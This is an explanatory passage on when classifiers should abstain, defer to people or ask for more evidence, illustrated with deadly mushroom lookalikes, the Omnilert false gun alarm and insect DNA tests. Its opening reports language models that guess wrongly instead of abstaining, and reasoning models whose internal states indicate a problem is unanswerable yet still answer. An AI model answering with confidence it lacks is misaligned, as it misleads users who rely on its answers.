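*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 text-only datasets that include questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Reasoning training made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training emphasizes. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models' internal states often indicate that a problem has no solution, but the models still give an answer. If the same is true when models classify photographs, a signal taken from inside the model could be more useful than its written reply.

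Tests of the latest models show large differences between developers. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis asks factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the "hallucination rate" as

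incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate therefore measures how often a model answers wrongly when it does not give the right answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported October 2026 rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

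These percentages exclude the questions a model answers correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% correctly, so its 11% amounts to wrong answers on about 5% of all questions. For Claude Opus 5.5, the published scores imply wrong answers on about 17% of all questions. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest factual accuracy of any model but guessed more often than its predecessor, so here too, higher accuracy did not mean more reliable abstention. But the test measures recall of facts, and a model that abstains when it lacks a fact may still fail to detect that a photograph leaves out the base of a mushroom's stem.

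## When to abstain

A system that estimates its uncertainty still needs a threshold above which it abstains. The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and on what happens to the cases the system leaves unclassified.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published the standard rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and abstaining costs *c*. If the most probable class has posterior probability *p*, answering has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The system should therefore answer when

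1 − *p* < *c*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *c*,

and abstain otherwise. If correct answers also have a cost, the same comparison gives a ratio, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) writes as (*w*ᵣ − *w*_c) / (*w*ₑ − *w*_c), where *w*ᵣ, *w*_c and *w*ₑ are the costs of abstaining, being right and being wrong. The system answers when 1 − *p* is below this ratio.

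In the colour example with equal base rates and *c* = 0.2, the system answers only when one class has a probability above 80%, so it abstains on scores between 0.36 and 0.64. It abstains on 78% of specimens and misclassifies 14% of the rest. The average loss per specimen falls from 0.31 without abstention to 0.19. With two classes, the higher probability is never below 50%, so abstaining never reduces the average loss if *c* is above 0.5.

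Chow also found that the abstention rate determines the error rate. If *c* rises slightly, the system starts answering cases whose top probability is just above 1 − *c*, and a share *c* of those answers will be wrong. Adding up these errors gives the total error rate. In principle, developers could estimate a system's error rate this way from unlabelled photographs, but only if its probabilities are correct.

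The probabilities need to be accurate near the threshold, but not everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when *c* is 0.2, it makes no difference whether a probability is 88% or 96%, because both are above the 80% threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

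### When one mistake is far worse

Let *p* now be the probability that a mushroom is deadly. Suppose that eating an edible mushroom gains 1, eating a deadly one loses 1,000, and declining costs nothing. The expected gain from eating is

(1 − *p*) · 1 − *p* · 1,000 = 1 − 1,001*p*,

which is positive only when *p* is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. For a gain *G* and a loss *L*, the threshold is *G* / (*G* + *L*).

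A system that can answer "edible", answer "deadly" or abstain needs two thresholds for *p*, the probability that the mushroom is deadly. Suppose the loss is 1,000 for calling a deadly mushroom edible, 1 for calling an edible one deadly, and 0.2 for abstaining. "Edible" is better than abstaining when 1,000*p* < 0.2, so *p* must be below 0.02%. "Deadly" is better than abstaining when 1 − *p* < 0.2, so *p* must be above 80%. The system abstains when *p* is between these thresholds.

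With thresholds this low, a seemingly tiny error in the estimated probability can reverse the decision. If a classifier gives a 0.05% chance of "deadly" when the true chance is 0.5%, the rule accepts the mushroom, although eating it has an expected loss equal to the value of four edible mushrooms. The figure of 1,000 is a judgement, and someone who puts the loss at 10,000 should require a probability below 1 in 10,001.

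### Why a colour-only system should always decline

In the colour example with equal base rates, the odds that a cap is deadly fall below 1 in 1,000 only when its score is below −0.19. About one edible specimen in 14 billion has such a score, so in practice the system should abstain on every mushroom.

Accepting more mushrooms than the rule allows would make the forager worse off. A cap at 0.40 is probably edible, but it has a 27% chance of being deadly, so accepting it has an expected loss of 268. Colour is not informative enough for this decision, even with a perfectly calibrated classifier, so the system needs another feature rather than a different threshold.

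The result changes only a little when deadly mushrooms are rarer. If 1 in 10 is deadly, the rule accepts about one edible specimen in 78,000. If 1 in 100 is deadly, it accepts specimens that score below 0.27, which include 3.5% of the edible ones and 0.25% of the deadly ones. The forager then has to examine about 100 caps to gain the value of one edible mushroom. That gain depends on the bell curve being accurate far from its centre, where there are few specimens to check it. If 0.5% of deadly mushrooms actually scored below 0.27, the forager would lose on average.

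### Coverage and selective risk

Costs are often hard to specify. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of choosing a cost for an autopilot that disengages. An alternative is to set an error limit and answer as many cases as possible within it, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls the bounded-improvement model.

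This approach uses two measures. Coverage is the share of cases on which the system gives an answer. Selective risk is the error rate, or average cost, on those cases. If *g*(*x*) is 1 when the system answers and 0 when it abstains, and ℓ is the loss from an answer, then

coverage = E[*g*(*x*)] and selective risk = E[ℓ · *g*(*x*)] / E[*g*(*x*)].

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. The table gives four points on the curve for the colour example, with equal base rates and both kinds of error weighted equally.

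| Scores on which the system answers | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 30.9% |
| Below 0.40 or above 0.60 | 37.5% | 17.8% |
| Below 0.30 or above 0.70 | 7.3% | 8.5% |
| Below 0.20 or above 0.80 | 0.6% | 3.6% |

At 100% coverage, the curve shows the ordinary error rate. To use the curve, a developer finds the highest coverage at which the risk is acceptable. Here, with a limit of 10% error, the system can answer for only about 11% of the specimens. A flat curve would mean that the system's confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right, so abstaining would be no better than discarding cases at random.

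Researchers often compare the curve with that of an imaginary oracle that declines the wrong answers first. In the colour example, the oracle would reach zero risk at 69% coverage, while the best real rule would still get about a quarter of its answers wrong at that coverage. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) divides this gap into five parts: overlap between the classes, a model too limited to fit the best rule, poor ranking of the cases, the randomness of a finite sample, and a remainder from implementation or changed conditions. In the colour example, the whole gap comes from overlap. The paper also proves that calibration cannot close the gap if it keeps the cases in the same order, because the system would still decline them in that order.

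When the deadly class is rare, selective risk, like the plain error rate, can be low even if the system calls a large share of deadly specimens edible. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) instead sets a separate error limit for each class and minimizes abstention subject to both limits. Suppose the system may call at most 1% of deadly mushrooms edible and at most 10% of edible ones deadly. In the colour example, it can answer "edible" below 0.32 and "deadly" above 0.58, but must abstain in between. If the two kinds are equally common, it abstains on about 70% of specimens. The paper proves how closely a system trained on a limited sample can approach this minimum, and that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

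### Guarantees from a finite sample

Chow's rule assumes known probabilities, but a real system has to learn from examples. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) ask whether such a system could answer some cases without being wrong. They assume that one of the classification rules under consideration is perfect, although nobody knows which. The system keeps every rule that fits the training examples and answers only when all of them agree.

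Suppose coccoras always had thicker volvas than death caps. If the thickest volva on a death cap in the training set measures 2 mm and the thinnest on a coccora measures 5 mm, the true boundary lies between those values. The system can safely classify anything outside that range and should decline anything inside it. No other strategy that guarantees zero errors can answer more cases. With a finite list of candidate rules, the share of declined cases shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of training examples.

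The guarantee disappears if the classes overlap, because then no rule is perfect. Even without overlap, a system that guarantees zero errors may have to decline everything. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct such a case with linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary. They also show that such a system can classify many more inputs when the data follow a mixture of bell curves.

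Geifman and El-Yaniv drop the requirement of a perfect rule and allow a small error rate. Their method starts with a trained network and a set of new labelled pictures. It ranks the pictures by the network's confidence, tries a threshold and counts the errors above it. If there are *k* errors in *m* answers, the upper limit on the true error rate is the value *b* that solves

Σ (*m* choose *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)^(*m* − *j*) = δ, summed over *j* from 0 to *k*,

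where δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. A binary search then looks for the threshold with the most coverage whose limit is below the target. Since the search tests several thresholds, the method divides δ among them.

The method was tested on a network that classified 93.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. With a target of 1% error at 99.9% confidence, it answered 78.6% of the test pictures and was wrong on 0.92% of those. The guarantee holds even when the confidence scores are poor, though the method then answers fewer pictures. The labelled pictures and the future ones must come independently from the same source, and the guarantee limits only the average error over all answers. If death caps were rare among the pictures it answered, a mushroom identifier could meet a 1% target while calling most of them edible.

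### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, generalize conformal prediction. Ordinary conformal sets limit how often the system leaves out the true class. Conformal risk control can limit any bounded loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. Let λ be the level of caution, *L*ᵢ(λ) the loss on labelled case *i*, and *B* the largest possible loss. The method chooses the lowest λ for which

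(*L*₁(λ) + … + *L*ₙ(λ) + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The extra *B* acts like one more case with the worst possible outcome. If the labelled cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the expected loss on the new case is at most α. In a test on images of gut polyps, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 labelled images to set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that the system missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the system missed 9.87% on average.

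For mushrooms, the loss could be 1 when the system calls a deadly specimen edible and 0 otherwise. As with conformal sets, an average over all mushrooms can hide errors on a rare deadly class, so developers should choose λ using only deadly specimens. Even if the system makes no errors on them, the formula requires 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ 1/1,000, so developers need at least 999 deadly specimens. With fewer, the method selects the most cautious setting, in which the system never answers "edible".

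The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of specimens that the developers might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too lenient. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee is stronger in this respect because it limits the chance of ending up with a system that exceeds the target.

The original method does not suit selective risk, which can rise as a system becomes more cautious. If one of ten answers is wrong, the risk is 10%, but if the system then withdraws five correct answers, the risk rises to 20%. Limiting selective risk to α is the same as keeping the average loss at or below zero, where the loss is 1 − α for a wrong answer, −α for a right one and 0 for an abstention. Withdrawing a right answer therefore raises its loss from −α to 0. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their method can fail badly when losses rise with caution. Their fix is to replace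 each loss with the largest one at any more cautious setting, but here that removes all credit for right answers, so the system would have to abstain every time.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantees by showing that the original proof depends on stability, which roughly means that one additional case hardly affects the chosen setting. A method that is stable for some other reason can therefore have a guarantee too. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also develops guarantees for finite samples. Both still require labelled cases that resemble the future ones.

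### Deferring to a person

Chow's rule charges the same amount for every abstention. When a person takes over the case, however, the cost depends on whether that person gets it right. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, therefore replace the fixed charge with the person's own loss:

(1 − *s*) · ℓ(model) + *s* · ℓ(person),

where *s* is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it answers. If the person's loss is the same on every case, this is equivalent to ordinary abstention. Otherwise, the model should sometimes answer despite being uncertain. Madras and colleagues give the example of a melanoma without pigment, which a model identifies poorly but a doctor might identify even less well. In their experiments, deferral improved the accuracy or fairness of the combined system, though the decision-makers were simulated.

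Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule when all errors cost the same: defer if the expert's chance of being right on this input is at least as high as the model's top probability. To learn the rule, they add a "defer" output to the network and train it with the loss

−log *q*(true class) − [expert was right] · log *q*(defer),

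where *q* is the probability the network gives to each output and the bracket is 1 or 0. The network can then concentrate on cases that the expert gets wrong, which matters when it is too small to learn everything.

Mozannar and Sontag prove that this loss is consistent, meaning that minimizing it over all possible functions gives both the best classifier and the best rule for deferring. Consistency does not limit the error rate of a system trained on a finite sample, but they also derive a bound on how well performance on the training sample carries over to new cases. Training requires examples of the expert's decisions, and the results apply only if the expert keeps deciding in the same way.

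Later work covers several experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) gives guarantees for training the classifier and deferral rule together, and for adding deferral to an existing classifier. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds a fee for each expert, and the best choice is the expert with the lowest expected total cost.

Suppose a mushroom has a 2% chance of being deadly, and the loss is 1,000 for eating a deadly mushroom and 1 for discarding an edible one. Discarding this mushroom has an expected loss of 0.98. A mycologist charges a fee of 0.3 in the same units, accepts 1 in 200 deadly mushrooms and rejects 1 in 20 edible ones, so the expected loss is 0.45 including the fee. A friend charges nothing and never rejects an edible mushroom, but accepts half of the deadly ones, for an expected loss of 10. The system should refer this mushroom to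 the mycologist, but if only the friend is available, it should tell the forager to discard it.

### A false alarm in Baltimore County

Deferral can also fail after a person has made the right decision. On 20 October 2025, Omnilert software flagged a possible gun in security footage of a student holding a bag of Doritos at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The software sends its alerts to people for review. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence of events.

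| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The system issues an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Safety staff and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives |

Police drew their guns, then handcuffed and searched the student. The principal had not noticed the cancellation. According to the Maryland news outlet The Banner, the state's inspector general for education found that anyone who enlarged the image on a phone could easily overlook the cancellation. The investigation also found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand as well as the bag. Fifteen people had received the alert.

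Omnilert told CNN that "the process functioned as intended" (Tsui and Sottile, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*). That reasonably describes the first two minutes, when the software flagged an ambiguous object and people correctly decided that it was not a gun. But someone who had no role in that decision could still see the original alert, and its picture was more prominent than the cancellation. The formulas for learning to defer assign no loss when the expert is correct, but in this case the police came even though the experts were correct.

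The inspector general's figures show how much work such a system can create. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school system over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If both figures describe the same period, fewer than 1 in 2,500 flagged objects required a call. Some of the alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so these figures don't establish that over 99% of the alerts were errors, as a lawsuit by four students alleges.

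In November 2026, the students sued the company, the police and the school district, among others (CBS News, *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, 2026). They allege that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. If the software often gives such high probabilities for false alarms, it is badly calibrated.

Raising the alert threshold would reduce false alarms but cause the software to miss more guns. Matthews also describes another lawsuit, which alleges that Omnilert's software failed to detect a handgun before a fatal shooting at a Nashville high school in January 2025. No court has established that claim. The two cases illustrate why a developer needs to consider both kinds of error when choosing a threshold.

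### The costs of abstaining

A forager loses very little by declining a mushroom, but a patient who declines a tablet they cannot identify may miss a dose of a medicine they need. Chow's approach can include this harm. Suppose that taking the right tablet gains 1, taking a wrong one loses 1,000 and missing the dose loses 9. The patient should then take the tablet if the chance that it is wrong is below 10/1,001, or about 1%, instead of 0.1%. These losses are hard to estimate and can differ greatly between patients.

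Too many referrals can also tire the people who review them. Suppose a detector flags 90% of dangerous cases and reviewers recognize 99% of those, so together they catch 89%. A more cautious setting flags 95% of dangerous cases but produces ten times as many alerts. If the reviewers become less attentive and recognize only 90% of the dangerous cases they see, the combined rate falls to 86%. Developers therefore need to measure the detector and the reviewers together, at the number of alerts the reviewers will receive in practice.

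Abstaining may also lead users to a worse source. Someone who reads "unable to identify" might ask a friend or rely on memories of mushrooms from another country. In the earlier example, the mushroom had a 2% chance of being deadly. If one in ten users eats it after the system abstains, the expected loss from abstaining is 1.9 per user rather than zero. A clear warning that the mushroom could be deadly would reduce the loss to 0.19 if only one user in 100 then ate it. The wording of an abstention can therefore matter as much as the threshold, and developers should test what users do after reading it.

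### Groups that abstention leaves behind

Abstention can raise average accuracy while making a system less accurate on some groups. Suppose a mushroom identifier has learned to associate baskets with edible species. Of 100 death caps photographed in baskets, it calls 60 edible with 99% confidence and 40 deadly with 70% confidence, so its accuracy on them is 40%. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 90%, it answers only the 60 that it gets wrong, and its accuracy on the photos it answers falls to zero.

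*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern in real data. The study used five datasets in which models rely on misleading cues, and divided each into groups by true class and cue. Average accuracy rose with abstention on all five. On CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities in which hair colour is correlated with gender, accuracy for the worst group fell. On three others, the results for the worst group were mixed. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, every group improved, but unequally. When the model answered only half of the questions, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second-worst.

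One mixed result involved chest X-rays and pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube to detect the condition. It then tends to miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, the ones who may still need a diagnosis. A doctor who reviews only the low-confidence cases may never see those the model misses with high confidence.

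Jones and colleagues show that abstention tends to magnify differences in accuracy between groups that already exist when the model answers everything. They therefore trained models to perform about equally well on every group before adding abstention, and abstaining then improved accuracy for all groups. Developers must know the groups during training to use this method, so they have to suspect the misleading cue in advance.

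Small groups may also receive fewer answers. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that abstention based on confidence penalizes them, and proposes abstaining only when the data contain enough evidence to reject both possible answers for a subgroup. This would avoid withholding answers from a group merely because it is small. For deadly lookalikes, however, a lack of evidence is a good reason to abstain. A mushroom identifier with three photographs of a rare species should not label it edible just because those photographs do not rule that out.

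### Too few deadly specimens

A threshold for a deadly class is difficult to verify because there are few deadly cases to test it on. Suppose a system accepts a share *r* of deadly mushrooms as edible. The chance that it makes no such error on *n* independent deadly specimens is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To find the largest *r* that is compatible with zero errors at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *r* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

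Geifman and El-Yaniv's formula reduces to the same equation when there are no errors. A system that makes no errors on 100 death caps could therefore still accept 3% of the death caps it sees later. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 deadly specimens with no errors, or about 4,700 with one. If the developers use the same specimens to test a dozen thresholds and split the 5% chance of a wrong conclusion among those tests, they need about 5,500 even with no errors.

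If 1 in 100 mushrooms is deadly, a random collection would need about 300,000 mushrooms to include 3,000 deadly ones. Developers can search for deadly specimens instead, because *r* does not depend on how common they are. But the specimens still have to resemble those that foragers photograph, including young, damaged and partly buried mushrooms. They also have to be independent, so thirty photographs of each of 100 death caps do not count as 3,000 specimens.

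One reply is that a limit of 1 in 1,000 on *r* may be stricter than necessary. A forager cares about the chance that an accepted mushroom is deadly, which also depends on the base rate. Suppose 1 in 100 mushrooms is deadly and the system accepts half of the edible ones. If it also accepts 4.95% of the deadly ones, about 1 in 1,000 accepted mushrooms is deadly. Zero errors on about 60 deadly specimens would be enough to support a limit of 4.95% on *r*.

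This reply has two weaknesses. Individual mushrooms can be much riskier than the average, and the threshold of 1 in 1,001 should still apply to them. The average also depends on a base rate that can change, as it did in California. If deadly mushrooms become ten times as common, about 1 in 90 of the mushrooms the same system accepts will be deadly.

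## Asking for more evidence or giving a less specific answer

When a system cannot safely classify a mushroom, it can ask for more evidence, such as a photograph of the stem base, or give a broader label, such as the genus, instead of just declining to answer.

### The value of a further test

A further test is worth making when the expected saving from better decisions exceeds the cost of the test. The saving is the expected fall in *h*, the expected loss of the best available action, which Bickford Smith and colleagues use to measure uncertainty. If *x* is the evidence so far and *z* is the test result, which nobody knows yet, the value of the information is

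*V* = *h*(*x*) − E[*h*(*x*, *z*)],

where E averages over the possible results. A test that costs *c* is worth making if *V* > *c*.

Suppose, as before, that discarding an edible mushroom loses 1 and eating a deadly one loses 1,000. If a mushroom has a 50% chance of being deadly, the expected loss is 0.5 for discarding it and 500 for eating it, so *h* is 0.5. A perfect test would reduce this to zero, so no test of that mushroom can be worth more than 0.5, half the value of an edible mushroom.

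A test has no value if the decision would be the same whatever the result. A National Academies Press text gives the example of an exercise test after which the probability of disease is 98% if the result is abnormal and 76% if it is normal. If a doctor would treat at either probability, the test cannot improve the decision.

### A second feature at the stem base

In the colour example with equal base rates, a system that uses only colour has to decline practically every mushroom. Suppose it can also score the stem base. Let *t* be that score, measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two classes. Edible specimens centre on −2 and deadly ones on +2, so the class means lie four standard deviations apart. Suppose also that the two features are independent within each class, so that an edible mushroom's colour gives no clue to its stem base. The odds from the two features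 then multiply, and the odds that a mushroom is deadly are

e^(10(*x* − 0.5)) · e^(4*t*).

The combined separation is √(1² + 4²) = 4.12 standard deviations. The lowest possible error is 1 − Φ(4.12/2), or about 2%, compared with 31% for colour alone. If the forager eats only mushrooms with less than a 1 in 1,001 chance of being deadly, the system now accepts about 65% of edible specimens and about 1 deadly specimen in 11,000.

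Checking the stem base is worth 0.28 of an edible mushroom on average across all specimens, but its value for a particular mushroom depends on the colour.

| Cap colour score | Chance of being deadly | Value of checking the stem base | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 12% | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| 0.40 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 73% | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 0.70 | 88% | 0.04 | 0.12 |

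If the effort of digging up the stem base counts as a loss of 0.1, digging is worthwhile for the first four mushrooms but not for the last, which is probably deadly anyway. Doctors face a similar choice between withholding treatment, testing and treating at once. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by Pauker and Kassirer, derives two probabilities of disease between which testing is the best option. For the mushrooms, with the same loss of 0.1 for digging, the thresholds are about 1 in 9,000 and 3 in 4. The forager can eat a mushroom without digging if the probability that it is deadly is below the lower threshold, and it is better to discard it without digging if the probability is above the upper one.

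A new feature can lower the error rate and still be almost useless. If the stem base separated the classes no better than colour does, the lowest possible error rate would fall from 31% to 24%, but the system could accept only about 1 in 68,000 edible specimens.

The figure of 1 in 11,000 deadly specimens is also sensitive to correlation between the features and to damage. If colour and stem base have a correlation of 0.25 within each class and the system treats them as independent, it accepts about 1 in 4,900 deadly specimens. If 1% of deadly mushrooms have stem bases that look edible, perhaps because the picker left the volva in the ground, the system accepts about 1 in 180 deadly specimens, and about 1 in 116 of the mushrooms it accepts is deadly. An app that asks for a picture of the stem base therefore also has to check that the picture shows the whole base.

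### Choosing which feature to ask for

A forager could also take a spore print, cut the mushroom open or send a sample for DNA testing. Active feature acquisition is the task of choosing, case by case, which feature to measure next and when to stop. Aronsson, Rahbar and Haghir Chehreghani (2025), in *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies*, give the usual objective, which is to minimize

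E[ℓ + α · *c*(*S*)],

where ℓ is the loss from the final answer, *S* is the set of features measured, *c*(*S*) is their total cost and α sets how heavily cost counts. In *AFABench* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, one "feature" can also be a group of measurements, such as a patch of pixels.

After each result, the system updates its probabilities and either picks another feature or stops. Developers can also set a firm limit on the cost per case, but some cases need more evidence than the limit allows. A mushroom identifier that reaches the limit while the mushroom could still be deadly should abstain, so its possible final answers must include abstaining.

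The simplest method considers only the next measurement. For each unmeasured feature, it calculates how much the entropy of the class probabilities is expected to fall, subtracts a penalty for measuring it, and picks the feature with the highest result. It stops if no result is positive. Aronsson and colleagues report that this often works well. For a forager, the value *V* would be a better measure than entropy because it accounts for how much worse one mistake is than the other.

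Looking only one step ahead can miss features that are useful only in combination. Suppose a basket contains equal numbers of four kinds of mushroom.

| | Volva | No volva |
|---|---|---|
| Pink spores | *Volvariella*, edible | Livid entoloma, poisonous |
| White spores | Death cap, deadly | Parasol, edible |

Half the pink-spored mushrooms are dangerous, and so are half the white-spored ones, so spore colour alone gives no information about danger. The same is true of the volva. A one-step method, which considers each feature on its own, would therefore check neither, although the two together show whether a mushroom is dangerous.

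Planning further ahead solves this problem but soon becomes impractical, because the number of possible combinations of results grows so fast. Even with all the probabilities known, finding the best plan is intractable in general. Some methods use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good outcomes, but Norcliffe, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* that it is hard to train for this task. Their alternative scores each feature across many possible values of the unmeasured features, and it outperformed a range of earlier methods on synthetic and real data.

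Most of these methods also need training examples with every feature measured. For mushrooms, each specimen would need photographs, a spore print and perhaps a DNA sequence. Ordinary photo collections rarely include spore prints or DNA sequences.

### DNA tests for doubtful insects

Bahng, Donnelly and colleagues (2025), in *What You See is (Usually) What You Get*, tested a system that uses DNA evidence only when a photograph of an insect may not be enough. Collecting DNA is expensive and often requires researchers to capture or kill the insect. They used BIOSCAN-1M, a collection of photographs and DNA sequences from more than one million insect specimens. About 84,000 of the specimens have a species label, covering 516 species.

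The system has one network for photographs and another for DNA. Both are prototype networks, which compare an input with typical examples of each class and can show the user which examples it resembled. The final score for each species is a weighted average of the two networks' scores.

Before anyone measures the DNA, the system uses the photograph to predict the DNA score of each species. Conformal prediction gives each predicted score a margin of error. The system then lowers the leading species' score by its full margin and raises every other species' score by its own. If the leading species still leads, the system skips the DNA test.

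Suppose the two networks have equal weight. The leading species has an image score of 8 and a predicted DNA score of 7, while its closest rival has 3 and 2. With a margin of 2, the leader's lowest total is (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5 and the rival's highest is (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5, so the photograph is enough. With a margin of 6, the leader's lowest total is 4.5 and the rival's highest is 5.5, so the system requires DNA.

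| System | Classified without DNA | Accuracy, averaged over species |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 100% | 79.06% |
| DNA only | 0% | 98.16% |
| Both, with DNA for every insect | 0% | 97.57% |
| Both, with DNA only when it might change the answer | 40.26% | 97.32% |

The system skipped two in five DNA tests and was 0.84 points less accurate than the network that used DNA for every insect. Most of the reduction in tests came from training the system to rely on photographs where it could. Without the two training terms that encouraged this, it skipped only 10.39% of the tests. A second design, a decision tree with some branches that use only photographs, skipped 76.15% but was 82.60% accurate.

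These results are encouraging for lookalikes, because many of the insects were hard to identify from photographs alone. But the reduction in testing is measured as a share of specimens, while accuracy is averaged over species, and a few species account for much of the collection. Most of the tests the system avoids may therefore be on common insects.

The stopping rule would also need to change for deadly species. At the setting in the table, the target is 95% confidence that DNA would not change the system's answer. In the tests, the system wrongly skipped DNA far less often than the permitted 5%, but even a 1% chance that the answer would change from "edible" to "deadly" is too high for a forager. A safer rule would require DNA whenever the result could move the probability of "deadly" across the forager's threshold.

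### Place and season can mislead

Place and season take almost no effort to record. They change the base rate of a deadly species, sometimes making it much more or less likely before anyone looks at the mushroom. That also makes them risky to rely on, because base rates can change while a system keeps using the old ones.

Suppose developers set the threshold for the two-feature system when 5% of specimens are deadly. The system then accepts 86% of edible specimens and about 1 deadly specimen in 800. About 1 in 13,000 of the mushrooms it accepts is deadly. If the deadly share rises to 50% and the threshold stays the same, the odds that any given mushroom is deadly rise by a factor of

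(0.50/0.50) / (0.05/0.95) = 19.

The proportion of deadly mushrooms among those accepted also rises about 19-fold, to 1 in 690. A mushroom that only just met the 1-in-1,001 rule now has a 1.9% chance of being deadly. Accepted mushrooms now produce an average loss of 0.45 each instead of a gain, although the two features work as well as before.

If developers know the new base rate, they only need to multiply the system's odds by 19 and keep the same rule. But measuring the base rate requires identified specimens from the same place and time, and reports of poisonings arrive only after people have eaten the mushrooms. During the California outbreak, the time of year was also misleading. The California Department of Public Health's *Outbreak of Severe Illness and Deaths* (2026) reported eight cases within four weeks in spring, after the normal peak season. A system that treated the late date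 as strong evidence against death caps would have understated the risk.

Developers can limit this danger by letting place and season raise the estimated risk but not lower it below a fixed minimum. If they always assume that at least half the specimens are deadly, a forager in a wood where only 5% are deadly can eat 65% of the edible specimens instead of 86%. That loss seems modest given the protection against an outdated map or calendar. Range maps improved some identifications in RealBirdID, but errors there carried no risk of poisoning.

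People who forage in a new country face the same problem. Suppose 1 in 10,000 mushrooms of a certain appearance is deadly where someone learned to forage, and 1 in 10 is deadly where they live now. The odds have risen about 1,100-fold. If their experience suggests that a mushroom has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being deadly, the chance is now about 1 in 90. Mushrooms can also move to new countries. Brandecker and colleagues note that the death cap is native to Europe and probably reached the United States in contaminated soil.

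### Giving a broader label

A system can also give a less specific answer when no further evidence is available. In hierarchical classification, the classes form a tree, with species at the bottom and broader groups such as genera and families above them. Because a group's probability is the sum of its species' probabilities, a broader label is always at least as likely to be correct as any narrower label within it.

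Deng, Krause and colleagues (2012), in *Hedging Your Bets*, developed an early method for choosing how specific to be. It gives each correct label a reward equal to the information it provides,

*r* = log₂(number of classes) − log₂(number of classes under the label),

and chooses the label with the highest value of (*r* + λ) · *p*, where *p* is the label's probability. Raising λ makes the system more cautious. The developers search for the λ that just reaches their accuracy target.

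Suppose there are 16 species in four genera of four. Naming a species gives 4 bits of information and naming a genus gives 2. An answer's score is its probability multiplied by the sum of its bits and λ. If one species has a probability of 60% and its genus has a probability of 95%, then with λ = 0 the species scores 2.4 and the genus 1.9, so the system names the species. With λ = 2, the species scores 3.6 and the genus 3.8, so it names the genus.

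A system that always named a specific class was right 41.5% of the time on 1,000 classes of ImageNet photographs. With a 90% accuracy target, the method named a specific class for 28% of the pictures and a broader group for 55%. It labelled the remaining 17% "entity", which is always correct but gives no information. The recognition system is long out of date, but the method can use probabilities from any classifier. It can also place some objects from unfamiliar classes in the right broader group.

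### Rewarding the most specific correct label

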